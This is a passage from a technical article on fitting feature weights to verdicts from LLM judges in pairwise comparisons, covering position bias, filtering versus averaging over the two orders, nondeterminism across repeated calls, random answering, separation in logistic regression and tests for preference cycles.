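The corresponding result for filtering is an original calculation, not a published one. It assumes that the two calls are independent once u and b are given. A wins both with probability σ(u + b)σ(u − b), and B wins both with probability (1 − σ(u + b))(1 − σ(u − b)). The odds for independent events multiply, so among the agreeing pairs the odds of A are

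e^(u + b) × e^(u − b) = e^(2u)

and the log-odds are exactly 2u. The order effect cancels, whatever its size. Every weight doubles, and the ratios between weights survive. In the example with u = 1 and b = 1, this is the 2 that came from 440 wins against 60.

The doubling would occur even for a judge with no order effect (b = 0), because requiring two independent verdicts to agree removes much of the noise, and logistic regression measures weights relative to noise. An analyst who filters and reports the size of the weights should at least disclose the filtering. Otherwise, someone who compares a filtered fit with an unfiltered one may conclude that the judge in the filtered fit weights every feature twice as heavily.

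Independence often fails, because the two calls share everything about the pair that the feature list leaves out. If a response contains a joke that the judge likes and no feature measures, the joke helps that response in both orders. At the extreme, a judge has no randomness at all, and verdicts on pairs with the same feature differences vary only because of such unmeasured influences. A then wins both calls when the total preference, measured and unmeasured, exceeds b, and B wins both when it falls below −b. With the regression's usual assumption about the noise, the log-odds among agreeing pairs are

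ln[σ(u − b) / σ(−u − b)]

If the judge leans to the first slot, the log-odds rise by 1 + D per unit of u when A and B are nearly equal in quality, so the weights grow by a factor between 1 and 2. For u = 1 and b = 1, the log-odds are 1.43 instead of 2. The result of averaging depends only on how often A wins in each order, not on whether the two calls are independent.

Current judges seem closer to the second case. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five judges that compare edited images. Repeating an identical call reversed 1.0% to 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, so most of what decided a verdict stayed the same between calls. Halving the filtered weights would therefore overcorrect for judges like these.

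### What the discarded pairs cost

Filtering is popular because it is simple and the verdicts it keeps are stable. *Rehearse* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out research, counts a verdict only if it is the same in both orders. This rule cut the spread between runs from 5.1 to 1.7 percentage points. In one of the study's settings, 78% of pairs received a verdict.

Filtering leaves much less data from other judges. Swapping the images reversed 60.9% of the verdicts of Qwen3.5-Plus, the most order-sensitive judge that Huang and colleagues tested, so filtering would discard most of its data. They say the rule "filters rather than resolves" the instability. A more lenient version also keeps a pair if the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other, but it still discards pairs for which the judge picks opposite winners in the two orders.

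Discarding pairs whose verdict changes when the order is swapped removes close pairs more often than clear-cut ones. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judges compare school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 96% of pairs in the quarter with the largest gaps in the teachers' ratings, but on only 66% in the quarter with the smallest. For Gemma-3-4B, a small model, the figures were 46% and 9%, so a filtered dataset from Gemma would contain about five times as many pairs from the largest-gap quarter as from the smallest.

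Brocai and Becker argue that close pairs matter little to a ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, changing the winner of a pair changes the log-likelihood of the data by the size of the gap in scores, so a mistake on a close pair has little effect. Their results fit this argument. Gemma's scores correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69, although only 22% of Gemma's verdicts stayed the same after a swap, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4-nano's. The argument is good for ranking texts but weaker for fitting weights, because the ratios between weights come mainly from close pairs on which the features conflict.

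Splits also help show how strong a preference is, because a split on a lopsided pair is rare and shows that the preference has a limit. If calls are independent and b is known, filtering out splits keeps about 88% of the information about u for the invented pair A and B (u = 0.5), but only about 17% for A and C (u = 2.4). Without the splits, A beats C in 99% of the remaining cases, and in a small dataset it may win every time. If it does, the estimated gap grows without limit. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas that feeds only order-stable pairs into a Bradley–Terry fit, allows for this by treating the ranks as the result and using the size of the scores only as a diagnostic. It also lists the unstable pairs separately, on the grounds that averaging would hide which comparisons the judge cannot settle.

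Finally, filtering removes the evidence about the order effect. Among split pairs, the odds that the judge picked the first slot twice rather than the second slot twice are e^(2b) if the calls are independent, whatever u is. Agreeing pairs contain no such evidence. When Liu and colleagues estimate each judge's order effect by fitting a separate preference for each pair, the pairs on which the same response always wins drop out of the calculation. So an analyst should count the splits in each direction before filtering.

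### Fitting the order term

Modelling uses the b·z term from the previous section. After fitting the regression, the analyst sets z to zero to predict the preference without the order effect.

If a judge provides probabilities as well as verdicts, averaging its log-odds over the two orders is a quick way to remove the order effect. Cai and colleagues' algebra shows that this works because (u + b) and (u − b) average to u. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, instead average the probability that A wins over the two orders, then fit scores and a separate measure of discrimination for each judge. This swap-averaging makes a judge that strongly favours one position look less discriminating than it is. In the running example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.50 average to 0.69, or 0.80 in log-odds, whereas log-odds of 2 and 0 average to 1. Averaging log-odds works less well when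 the probabilities are nearly 0 or 1, because tiny errors in them become large errors in log-odds.

An older correction amounts to the same model. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) multiplies the odds of the first response by a constant, chosen so that each slot wins half the time over a balanced set of comparisons. This adds the constant's logarithm to the log-odds, so that logarithm corresponds to −b.

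OSCAR applies the idea to many judges at once:

log-odds(first response preferred) = γ · (s(first) − s(second)) + b + length term + family term

Here s is a chatbot's score, which is the same for all judges, and γ is the judge's sensitivity, the slope that measures how strongly it responds to differences in score. Each judge has its own γ, b, length term and term for responses from its own model family. Ties count as half a win. The purpose is to avoid mistaking an order effect for low sensitivity, since evaluators use sensitivity to decide which judges to trust.

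### The evidence from OSCAR

Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 65,208 verdicts from an earlier study, in four datasets with 10 to 20 judges each. Their most direct test used the In-House dataset, with 18 judges and 990 questions. They estimated the chatbots' scores and each judge's order effect on 594 questions. They then refitted each judge's slope twice on 198 other questions, once without an order term and once with the order effect estimated earlier.

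For 15 judges, the slope without the order term divided by the slope with it was finite and positive, and this ratio followed 1 − D² closely. The logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 1.03 times the predicted ones. Llama-4-Scout, which strongly favours the second slot, had a slope of 0.36 without the order term and 0.67 with it. Most judges' slopes changed much less. Adding the order term raised the slope for 14 of the 15 judges, but the confidence interval for the increase excluded zero for only six.

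Averaging the two orders caused only a small error for a typical judge in this dataset. Across the 15 judges, swap-averaged slopes were a median of 93% as large as those from the order-adjusted fit. The error was serious for the few judges with a strong lean toward one position, such as Llama-4-Scout, whose slopes were 54% as large, and gemma-3n-E4B, at 71%.

These tests compare one fit with another, because nobody knows a real judge's true slope. Liu and colleagues measured the error directly in simulations where the true slopes were known. With 10,000 verdicts, the typical error in a slope was 0.19 with no bias terms, 0.05 with the order term alone and 0.04 with the full model.

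The order term also improved predictions of verdicts on new questions. Log loss, an error measure that penalizes confident mistakes most, fell by 14–23% across the four datasets. Adding length and family terms helped little. On In-House, the loss fell from 0.623 to 0.482 with the order term and to 0.481 with all three. But a large drop is weaker evidence for the other weights than it seems, because a model with an order term can easily predict a judge that nearly always picks the first response, even if the other weights are poorly estimated.

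Adding an order term to the fit changed two results that people might use to make decisions. On three of the four datasets, it changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivities. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, moved from 19th to 15th of 20 judges on UltraFeedback, a collection of model responses. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, the fit without an order term ranked claude-v1 first among six chatbots. With the order term, GPT-4 came first, and the whole ranking matched one based on 1,689 human votes. However, the order term swapped only the top two chatbots, and it improved predictions of human votes only slightly, reducing log loss from 0.569 to 0.560.

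### A judge that nearly always picks the first slot

Modelling the order effect did not uncover sound preferences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Given the same two In-House responses in both orders, this judge chose the first slot in more than 99% of its verdicts. Without an order term, it ranked 17th of the 18 judges by sensitivity. In the held-out test, its slope was 0.10 without the order term and zero with it.

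That zero doesn't prove that the model has no preferences. If it picks the first of two equal responses 99% of the time, D is 0.98 and 1 − D² is about 0.04. Averaging shrinks the weights by this factor, and each verdict on a close pair carries only this fraction of the information about u that it would from a judge with no lean. The analyst would need about 25 times as many verdicts for the same precision, or 2.8 times as many with D = 0.8. An order term corrects the expected size of the weights but can't recover the missing information. Filtering does no better here, since it would keep only about 2% of evenly matched pairs if the calls were independent.

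For such a judge, it is better to change the judging prompt or use another model. A weight near zero with a wide interval should not be reported as evidence that correctness has no effect on the judge's verdicts.

### When the ratios fail

If a judge has the same order effect on every prompt, averaging shrinks all its weights by roughly the same factor, so the ratios between them are nearly right. The ratios become less accurate when the order effect and the features both differ between prompts.

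Suppose a judge gives correctness and warmth a weight of 1 each. Half its prompts are factual questions, where responses differ only in correctness and the judge has no order effect. The other half are requests for personal advice, where responses differ only in warmth and the judge has a net lean of 0.8. Averaging leaves the fitted weight on correctness at 1 but cuts the fitted weight on warmth to about 0.36. The analyst then wrongly reports that the judge weights correctness nearly three times as heavily as warmth.

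Adding one order term for all prompts does not help. The average lean is 0.4, so the fitted b is about 0.85, which is too large for the factual questions and too small for the advice. For nearly equal responses, the regression gives weights of 1.19 and 0.43. Both are larger than under averaging, but their ratio is exactly as wrong. The table compares the treatments in this example.

| Treatment | Correctness | Warmth |
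|---|---|---|
| True weights | 1 | 1 |
| Swap-averaging | 1 | 0.36 |
| One order term for all prompts | 1.19 | 0.43 |
| A separate order term for each kind of prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering, independent calls | 2 | 2 |
| Filtering, judge without randomness | 1 | 1.8 |

Filtering gives the right ratio if the calls are independent. If the judge has no randomness, filtering errs in the opposite direction and makes warmth look almost twice as important as correctness. A large difference between the averaged and filtered ratios is therefore a useful warning that the order effect varies, and checking for it requires no extra calls.

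The example is extreme, but judges' order bias does vary with the material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini's order biases on single questions cancelled out overall. For a judge like this, a single order term is near zero, and the fit is no better than averaging.

OSCAR gives each judge one order term, but its held-out match to 1 − D² does not show that one term is enough. In the example, removing the single order term multiplies both weights by 0.84, from 1.19 to 1 and from 0.43 to 0.36. The formula predicts this factor, 1 − 0.4², from the average lean of 0.4, even though no prompt has that lean.

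The remedy is to let b differ between kinds of prompt, by giving each kind its own order column that is zero for prompts of every other kind. Each kind then needs enough data to estimate its own b. With 400 independent verdicts on fairly close pairs, the standard error of b is about 0.1, which is small enough to tell a strong lean from none. If the lean depends on something the analyst didn't use to sort the prompts, such as how long both responses are, each column still averages over different leans.

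## Repeating calls: what more samples fix

A judge can give different verdicts on identical calls, even with the responses in the same order. Run-to-run disagreement is the chance that two identical calls return different verdicts. If a judge picks A with probability p on every call and never calls a tie, the chance is 2p(1 − p), or 50% when p = 0.5 and 18% when p = 0.9. Averaging over repeated calls reduces this noise, but it improves the fitted weights less than one might expect.

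### Why identical calls disagree

Part of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, turns the results into probabilities and draws one token at random from them. A lower temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely, and at temperature zero the model always picks it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 11 judges score essays repeatedly at temperatures of 0.7 and zero, and found that temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge.

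The rest of the variation remains at temperature zero. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digits. This rarely matters because the most likely token usually stays the same. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap them, and all the text after that point may then differ.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the varying order of addition to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. That number depends on traffic, which a customer can neither see nor control. The article rejects the common explanation that a chip's many processors finish at unpredictable times. The company's engineers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on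 one chip and got identical results to the last bit. Anyone who runs an open-weight judge has more control, including over the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size at temperature zero, and found that results varied substantially with a common 16-bit format but hardly at all with 32-bit numbers.

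Unstable verdicts may also come from routing within the model and between machines. Many large models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, and the choice can depend on which other requests are in the batch. Providers also spread requests over different generations of hardware. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists rounding and both kinds of routing as likely causes but measures only their combined effect.

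### How often verdicts change

Published flip rates are not directly comparable because papers count flips differently. A judge that picks A on 80% of calls, with no ties and no order effect, would have a flip rate of 32% by Ayyagari's measure, which is how often two runs disagree. *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts how often a repeat differs from an initial verdict, which would also give 32% on average. *The Coin Flip Judge?* counts the share of trials outside the majority verdict, which would give 20%. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, combines one call in each order into a win, tie or loss and counts how often that outcome changes between runs, which would give 49% if all verdicts are equally strong. For leading judges, *Jagged Judges* reports actual rates of 2–9%.

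Ayyagari ran four judges at temperature zero on one cloud platform. Each judge compared ten chatbots with a fixed baseline on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and repeated every comparison ten times. Three of the judges also completed AlpacaEval. The table shows how often two runs of the same comparison disagreed.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
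| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These rates are lower bounds because Ayyagari did not stop the platform from answering repeated requests with cached responses. If the platform did this more often for Haiku, caching explains part of the 40-fold range.

Most comparisons got the same verdict in every run. Gemini's verdict changed at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. This disagreement rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge, so the judges differed in how often their verdicts changed but hardly at all in how evenly those verdicts split. The rate also depends on the number of runs. With ten runs, one dissenting verdict gives a rate of 20% and an even split gives 56%. If a given response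 is equally likely to win any number of runs from one to nine, the average rate is about 41%.

Gemini's overall results were stable because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. No chatbot switched between beating the baseline and losing to it, and the top one, top three and top five contained the same chatbots in every run. Chatbots that were nearly tied did change places, as Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B (AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%) did in four of the ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results were less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

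Yorke found a sharper contrast between stable totals and unstable individual verdicts. GPT-4.1 judged answers from two closely matched models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, on 500 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. Three runs of the same setup at temperature zero gave GPT-4.1 mini totals of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, yet on average 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between two runs. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. Yorke suggests that the rate is higher than Ayyagari's partly because the models were so close and each outcome combines two calls.

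Only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other. The other verdicts that changed moved into or out of a tie. An analyst who drops ties will therefore fit the weights to a somewhat different set of prompts after each run.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* had two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of strong answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. The verdicts differed from the majority 13.6% of the time. If there were no ties, two runs would disagree between 14% and 24% of the time, depending on how the minority verdicts are spread over the questions. But the answers appeared in random order, so the rate mixes noise with any order effect. The paper's evidence for order effects on single questions is weaker than it looks, because "A" means the answer shown first in one part of the paper and GPT-4o-mini's answer in another. A steady preference for one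 answer could account for some of these effects.

The same study measured how many trials it takes to match the majority verdict of all 50. One trial matched it 86.6% of the time, and 11 trials were enough for 95% on average. The 14 most stable questions needed three trials, while the other 15 needed more than 50.

A majority vote is useful for labelling a single pair, but it distorts a regression. If the invented judge picks A on 62% of calls, the majority of 11 independent calls picks A about 80% of the time. The log-odds rise from 0.5 to about 1.4, so the preference looks nearly three times as strong. Fitting the regression to A's share of the 11 verdicts instead keeps the log-odds at 0.5 on average, and the repeats still reduce the noise.

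### More prompts or more repeats

In practice p differs between prompts. Suppose an analyst estimates a win rate from n prompts with R calls on each. If the prompts are a random sample and the calls on each prompt are independent given p, then

variance of the win rate = [Var(p) + E p(1 − p)/R] / n

Var(p) measures how much p varies between prompts, and E p(1 − p) is the average noise in one call. Repeating calls reduces only the second term, while adding prompts reduces both. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) derives the same formula for repeated responses to a prompt.

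Suppose two runs disagree 5% of the time and the win rate is 50%. The disagreement rate is the average of 2p(1 − p), so the average of p(1 − p) is 0.025. A single verdict has a variance of 0.25 at that win rate, which leaves 0.225 for Var(p). Judge noise is therefore a tenth of the single-run variance. Even unlimited repeats would cut the standard error by only about 5%, since √0.9 is about 0.95.

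| Design | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one call each | 500 | 2.24 points |
| 500 prompts, two calls each | 1,000 | 2.18 points |
| 500 prompts, unlimited calls | unlimited | 2.12 points |
| 1,000 prompts, one call each | 1,000 | 1.58 points |

New prompts also cost more than repeats, because someone has to generate the responses and measure their features. In this example, a second call on every pair is a better use of money only if preparing a new prompt costs more than 18 judge calls. Repeats help more when the judge is noisier. If two runs disagree 20% of the time, judge noise makes up 40% of the variance, and unlimited repeats would cut the standard error by 23%.

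The formula describes a win rate, but feature weights behave similarly because repeating a call adds no new feature differences. The formula also shows why repeats should not count as independent data. With ten calls on each of 500 prompts, the standard error is 2.1 points, but treating the calls as 5,000 independent verdicts understates it as 0.7. A cluster bootstrap avoids this mistake by resampling whole prompts with all their verdicts.

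Ayyagari's results are consistent with this. Six of the nine neighbouring pairs in Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking could not be separated when the analysis allowed only the prompts to vary. Three pairs were unresolved when only the runs varied, and six when both did.

Repeats matter more when the analyst compares two things on the same prompts, because differences between prompts then partly cancel. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that variation in a language model's answers to the same test question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated answers cut the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. An analyst who tests two wordings of a judging prompt on the same pairs may see a similar benefit.

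### Errors that come back on every call

Averaging repeated calls estimates the judge's average verdict, including any bias in it. If every call shows the responses in the same order, that bias includes the order effect, so a second call is more useful with the order reversed. Repeating identical calls on a small subset of pairs is then enough to measure the noise separately.

In Sunkavalli's essay study, judges were consistent even when they were biased. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below it, but nine judges reached the study's reliability threshold with a single call and the other three needed two. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further from the human scores than two trained raters were from each other. Sunkavalli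 concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". In a pairwise verdict, equal harshness towards both responses would cancel out, but a preference for longer responses or for the first slot would not.

Repeated votes also share mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several votes from the same judge at a temperature of 0.7 and took the majority verdict. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between the errors of two votes on the same pair was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. In the variance formula, with p as the chance of a correct vote on a given pair, this correlation is the share of single-run variance that comes from Var(p).

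Predicting accuracy on LLMBar as if the votes were independent gave a median error of 7.8 percentage points. Allowing the chance of a correct vote to differ between pairs reduced that error to 0.8 points. Juries of different models also did worse than independence would predict, so adding other judges does not guarantee independent errors.

### Random answers

Some noise changes the weights themselves. Suppose a judge ignores the responses on a fraction α of calls and picks at random. Its probability of choosing A is then

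(1 − α)σ(u) + α/2

At u = 0 this probability is one half, so random answering favours neither response. But the probability rises with u only 1 − α times as fast as it would without random answering, so when u is near 0 every fitted weight is multiplied by 1 − α. With α = 0.2, the invented judge's weights of 1.5 and 0.4 become 1.2 and 0.32. More calls make these estimates more precise but don't correct the shrinkage.

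Random answering shrinks the log-odds of lopsided pairs more, because even the best response wins at most 90% of the time. In the invented example, response A's log-odds against C fall from 2.4 to 1.61, 67% of their true size. Swap-averaging instead shrinks the log-odds of close pairs most. An analyst can look for random answering by repeating pairs with an obvious winner. An ordinary logistic judge almost never gets these wrong, but a judge with α = 0.2 still picks the wrong response about 10% of the time. The regression can then include α as an extra parameter.

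Software can create random answers too. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini's answers contained no readable verdict, mostly because they ran past the length limit. If a program replaced those missing verdicts with coin flips, α would be about 0.24, and if it recorded them all as "A", it would create an order effect. Requiring a fixed answer format almost eliminated the problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with debating judges, the software recorded missing first-round verdicts as "A" and didn't log how often.

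### Temperature and infinite weights

For a judge that outputs only "A" or "B", temperature divides the log-odds. If the invented judge's weights are 1.5 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, they are 3.0 and 0.8 at 0.5, and their ratio is unchanged. This rule is exact only if the features capture everything the judge responds to, because lowering the temperature does not remove the effect of unmeasured features. For a judge that reasons first, the rule is at best a rough guide. With either kind of judge, the sizes of weights are comparable only between fits at the same temperature, and more repeats at one temperature do not reveal the weights at another.

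As the temperature approaches zero, the rule makes the weights grow without limit. The same can happen in fits to real data. Suppose ten pairs differ only by one point of correctness, and the judge picks the more correct response every time. If correctness has weight w, the probability of these verdicts is σ(w)^10, which is 13% for a weight of 1.5 and 94% for a weight of 5. This probability keeps rising with w, so no finite weight fits best.

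Statisticians call this separation, meaning that some combination of weights predicts every verdict correctly. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018) cites Albert and Anderson's 1984 proof that logistic regression gives an infinite estimate exactly when the data are separated, including borderline cases where some pairs fall exactly on the dividing line. A deterministic judge does not always cause separation, because unmeasured influences usually make some verdicts contradict the measured features. Long feature lists make it more likely. If a fit used 87 features, as Cao and colleagues' did, but fewer than 87 pairs, some set of weights would almost always predict every verdict.

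Separation means that the data put no upper limit on the weights. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) points out that it does not show the judge is certain to follow the features. The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression subtracts a multiple of the squared weights from the log-likelihood. In the ten-pair example, subtracting w²/2 gives a weight of 1.6, and a penalty one tenth as strong gives 3.4. Firth's method uses a penalty that also reduces the bias of ordinary logistic regression. Here it amounts to adding half a win and half a loss, which gives ln(10.5/0.5), or about 3.0. All three weights are positive, but their size depends heavily on the penalty.

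Repeated calls can make this dependence harder to notice. If the analyst enters ten identical verdicts for each pair as separate rows, the log-likelihood grows tenfold while the ridge penalty stays the same. The feature weight rises from 1.6 to 3.4, although the judge is deterministic and the repeats add no information. Counting each row as a tenth of an observation prevents this.

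## Testing whether the judge's preferences form cycles

Showing pairs in both orders and repeating calls can establish how strongly a judge prefers A to B, but not whether its preferences on different pairs are consistent with each other, as additive structure requires. The clearest inconsistency is a cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences.

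An ordinary preference dataset can't reveal cycles because it has only one pair of responses per prompt, and any preference between two responses can be explained by giving the preferred one a higher score. A regression on such data may fit badly, but missing features would also cause a bad fit.

### What to collect

A test for cycles needs at least three responses to the same prompt and verdicts on every pair among them. Judging three pairs in both orders with five repeats takes 30 calls per prompt. Adding responses means fewer calls per triple, since eight responses form 28 pairs but 56 triples. These triples share verdicts and so are not independent, and the analyst should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. SAGE already has a suitable structure, with six answers per question and all 15 pairs judged in both orders.

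If there are too many pairs to compare, the analyst can compare a random subset and use only the complete triples, those whose three pairs were all compared. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of cycles among complete triples is an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples. But complete triples quickly become scarce as the subset shrinks. If the analyst compares 40% of the pairs, only about 6% (0.4³) of the triples are complete.

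Each pair needs to be shown in both orders because an order effect alone can produce a cycle. Suppose an additive judge gives A a score of 0, B a score of 0.6 and C a score of 1.2, and adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. The analyst always shows A before B, B before C and A before C. Then A beats B with log-odds of −0.6 + 1 = 0.4, B beats C with 0.4, and C beats A with 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. This is a cycle, and repeating the comparisons in the same order only confirms it. If all three orders are reversed, C beats both A and B, and B beats A, so there is no cycle. Averaging the log-odds over the two orders recovers the true score differences.

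### Measures, from the weakest to the strictest

The simplest measure is the share of triples that are circular. It requires one winner per pair, for example by majority vote over all calls. In every triple without a cycle, exactly one response beats the other two. If response i beats k(i) of the other responses, it is the winner of k(i)(k(i) − 1)/2 such triples. With n responses, therefore,

circular triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ k(i)(k(i) − 1)/2

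In 1940 Kendall and Smith proposed a coefficient of consistency, ζ, equal to 1 minus the ratio of this count to the largest count possible. For n responses, the largest count is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. A judge without cycles scores 1 and a judge with as many as possible scores 0. Values of ζ are hard to compare between studies with different numbers of responses. For a judge that chooses at random, a quarter of triples are circular on average however many responses there are, but the average ζ is 0.75 with three responses, 0.30 with eight and 0.09 with thirty.

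Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter requirement that uses probabilities instead of winners. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) measures violations by the average shortfall. The judge in the earlier example, which prefers A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 60%, has no cycle but falls short by 10 percentage points. Such a judge can produce a misleading ranking on a leaderboard that uses C as its baseline. B ranks first because it beats C 70% of the time and A beats C only 60%, even though the judge prefers A to B 70% of the time.

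Additivity is stricter again, since it allows only 84% for A over C in this example. A rate of 75% would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but not additivity. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measure the distance from additivity with a "soft non-transitivity deviation". For each pair in a triple, they predict the win rate from the log-odds of the other two pairs. They compare prediction and observation with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two agree, and average over the three pairs. For the judge above, the predictions are 84% for A over C, where the judge gives 60%, and 39% for each of the other pairs, where it gives 70%. (The formula as printed has a sign reversed. The predicted log-odds of A over B should be those of A over C minus those of B over C.)

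An order effect can inflate the deviation even when the judge's preferences form no cycles, because the formula computes the divergence on each call's probabilities before averaging. Suppose a judge gives the first slot a 98% probability of winning on every pair, and the analyst shows A before B, B before C and A before C. The last two pairs then imply that A beats B 50% of the time, but the observed probability is 98%.

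### How many cycles noise produces

A judge with no cyclic preferences still produces circular triples by chance. If a judge picks each winner at random, the three comparisons in a triple have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles, so on average 25% of triples are circular.

A judge that isn't guessing can come close to this. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, an exactly additive judge picks A over C 69% of the time. With one call per pair, the chance of a cycle is

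0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31 + 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69 = 0.22

Cycles are less likely when the judge's preferences are clearer. For the invented judge's three responses, with win rates of 62%, 87% and 92%, the chance of a cycle is 9%. Repeated calls reduce this chance slowly. A majority vote over 11 independent calls per pair lowers the 22% chance of a cycle only to about 10.5%.

The observed share of cycles must therefore be compared with the share an additive judge would produce from the same number of calls. One way is to fit a score to each response, along with an order term, then simulate verdicts from the fit and count the cycles. With few calls per pair, the fitted scores tend to be too far apart, so the simulated judge is too decisive and produces too few cycles. This makes the real judge look more cyclic than it is.

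The direction of the cycles provides another check. For every additive judge, the two directions are equally likely, as in the calculation above, where both products equal 0.11. The chance of A over B over C over A, divided by the chance of the reverse cycle, is the product of the three odds around the triangle. The logarithm of this ratio is L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A), which is zero for an additive judge. So if an analyst runs the judge on the same triple many times, noise alone should produce cycles equally often in both directions, while a real cyclic preference will produce one direction more often. An order effect also shifts the log ratio, but reversing all three displays reverses the shift, so averaging the two log ratios removes it. The check assumes that the calls are independent.

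### Splitting preferences into scores and cycles

The Hodge decomposition, which splits pairwise preferences into scores and a cyclic remainder, is also based on the sum around a triangle. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) applied the decomposition to rankings in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*.

Suppose a judge's log-odds, excluding any order effect, are 1.0 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A. These sum to 2.1, whereas an additive judge's would sum to zero. Dividing the 2.1 equally among the three pairs gives each a cyclic part of 0.7, and subtracting that from each pair's log-odds leaves the additive part.

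| Pair | Log-odds | Cyclic part | Additive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B over C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| C over A | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The additive part sums to zero, so it corresponds to scores of about 0.23 for A, −0.07 for B and −0.17 for C. No other scores fit the judge's log-odds with a smaller squared error. The squared log-odds sum to 1.73, with 1.47 from the cyclic part and 0.26 from the additive part, so about 85% of the total is cyclic.

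No weighted sum of response features can fit that 85%. The regression's prediction for A against C is the sum of its predictions for A against B and B against C, so its predictions around the triangle sum to zero whatever the features and weights are. A neural network that scores each response separately can't fit it either, because its scores cancel in the same way. The best additive fit here predicts that A beats C 60% of the time, but the judge picks C 57% of the time.

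With one pair per prompt, the cyclic part is still in the data but cannot be detected. If the dataset contains only A and B, the regression fits the differences between those two responses to log-odds of 1.0, of which the scores account for 0.3. Over many prompts, cyclic parts unrelated to the features shrink the weights, as any other omitted influence would. They bias the weights if the dataset keeps sampling the same side of the cycle, as it might when one model's long answers are always compared with another model's short ones. A leaderboard's ranking can similarly depend on its choice of baseline. For this judge, A ranks first if the baseline is B, B ranks first if it is C, and C ranks first if it is A.

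For larger sets of responses, Jiang and colleagues show that scores exist if every pair has been compared and the preferences around every triangle sum to zero. If some pairs are missing, a longer loop can have a nonzero sum even when every complete triangle sums to zero. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) extends the decomposition to comparisons made in both orders by first separating out the position bias.

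The decomposition should start from log-odds. If the analyst codes single verdicts as +1 and −1 instead, a judge with a perfectly consistent ranking gets a sum of 1 or −1 around every triangle, and 11% of its squared preferences look cyclic. But estimating log-odds takes many calls. For the judge with win rates of 70%, 70% and 60%, the sum around the triangle is 1.3, and estimating it with a standard error of half that size takes about 33 calls per pair, or 100 for the triple. It is more practical to average the squared cyclic part over many triples and subtract the expected contribution of sampling noise. If a judge answers immediately and its provider reports token probabilities, the analyst can get the log-odds directly from those probabilities.

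### Cycles in GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo

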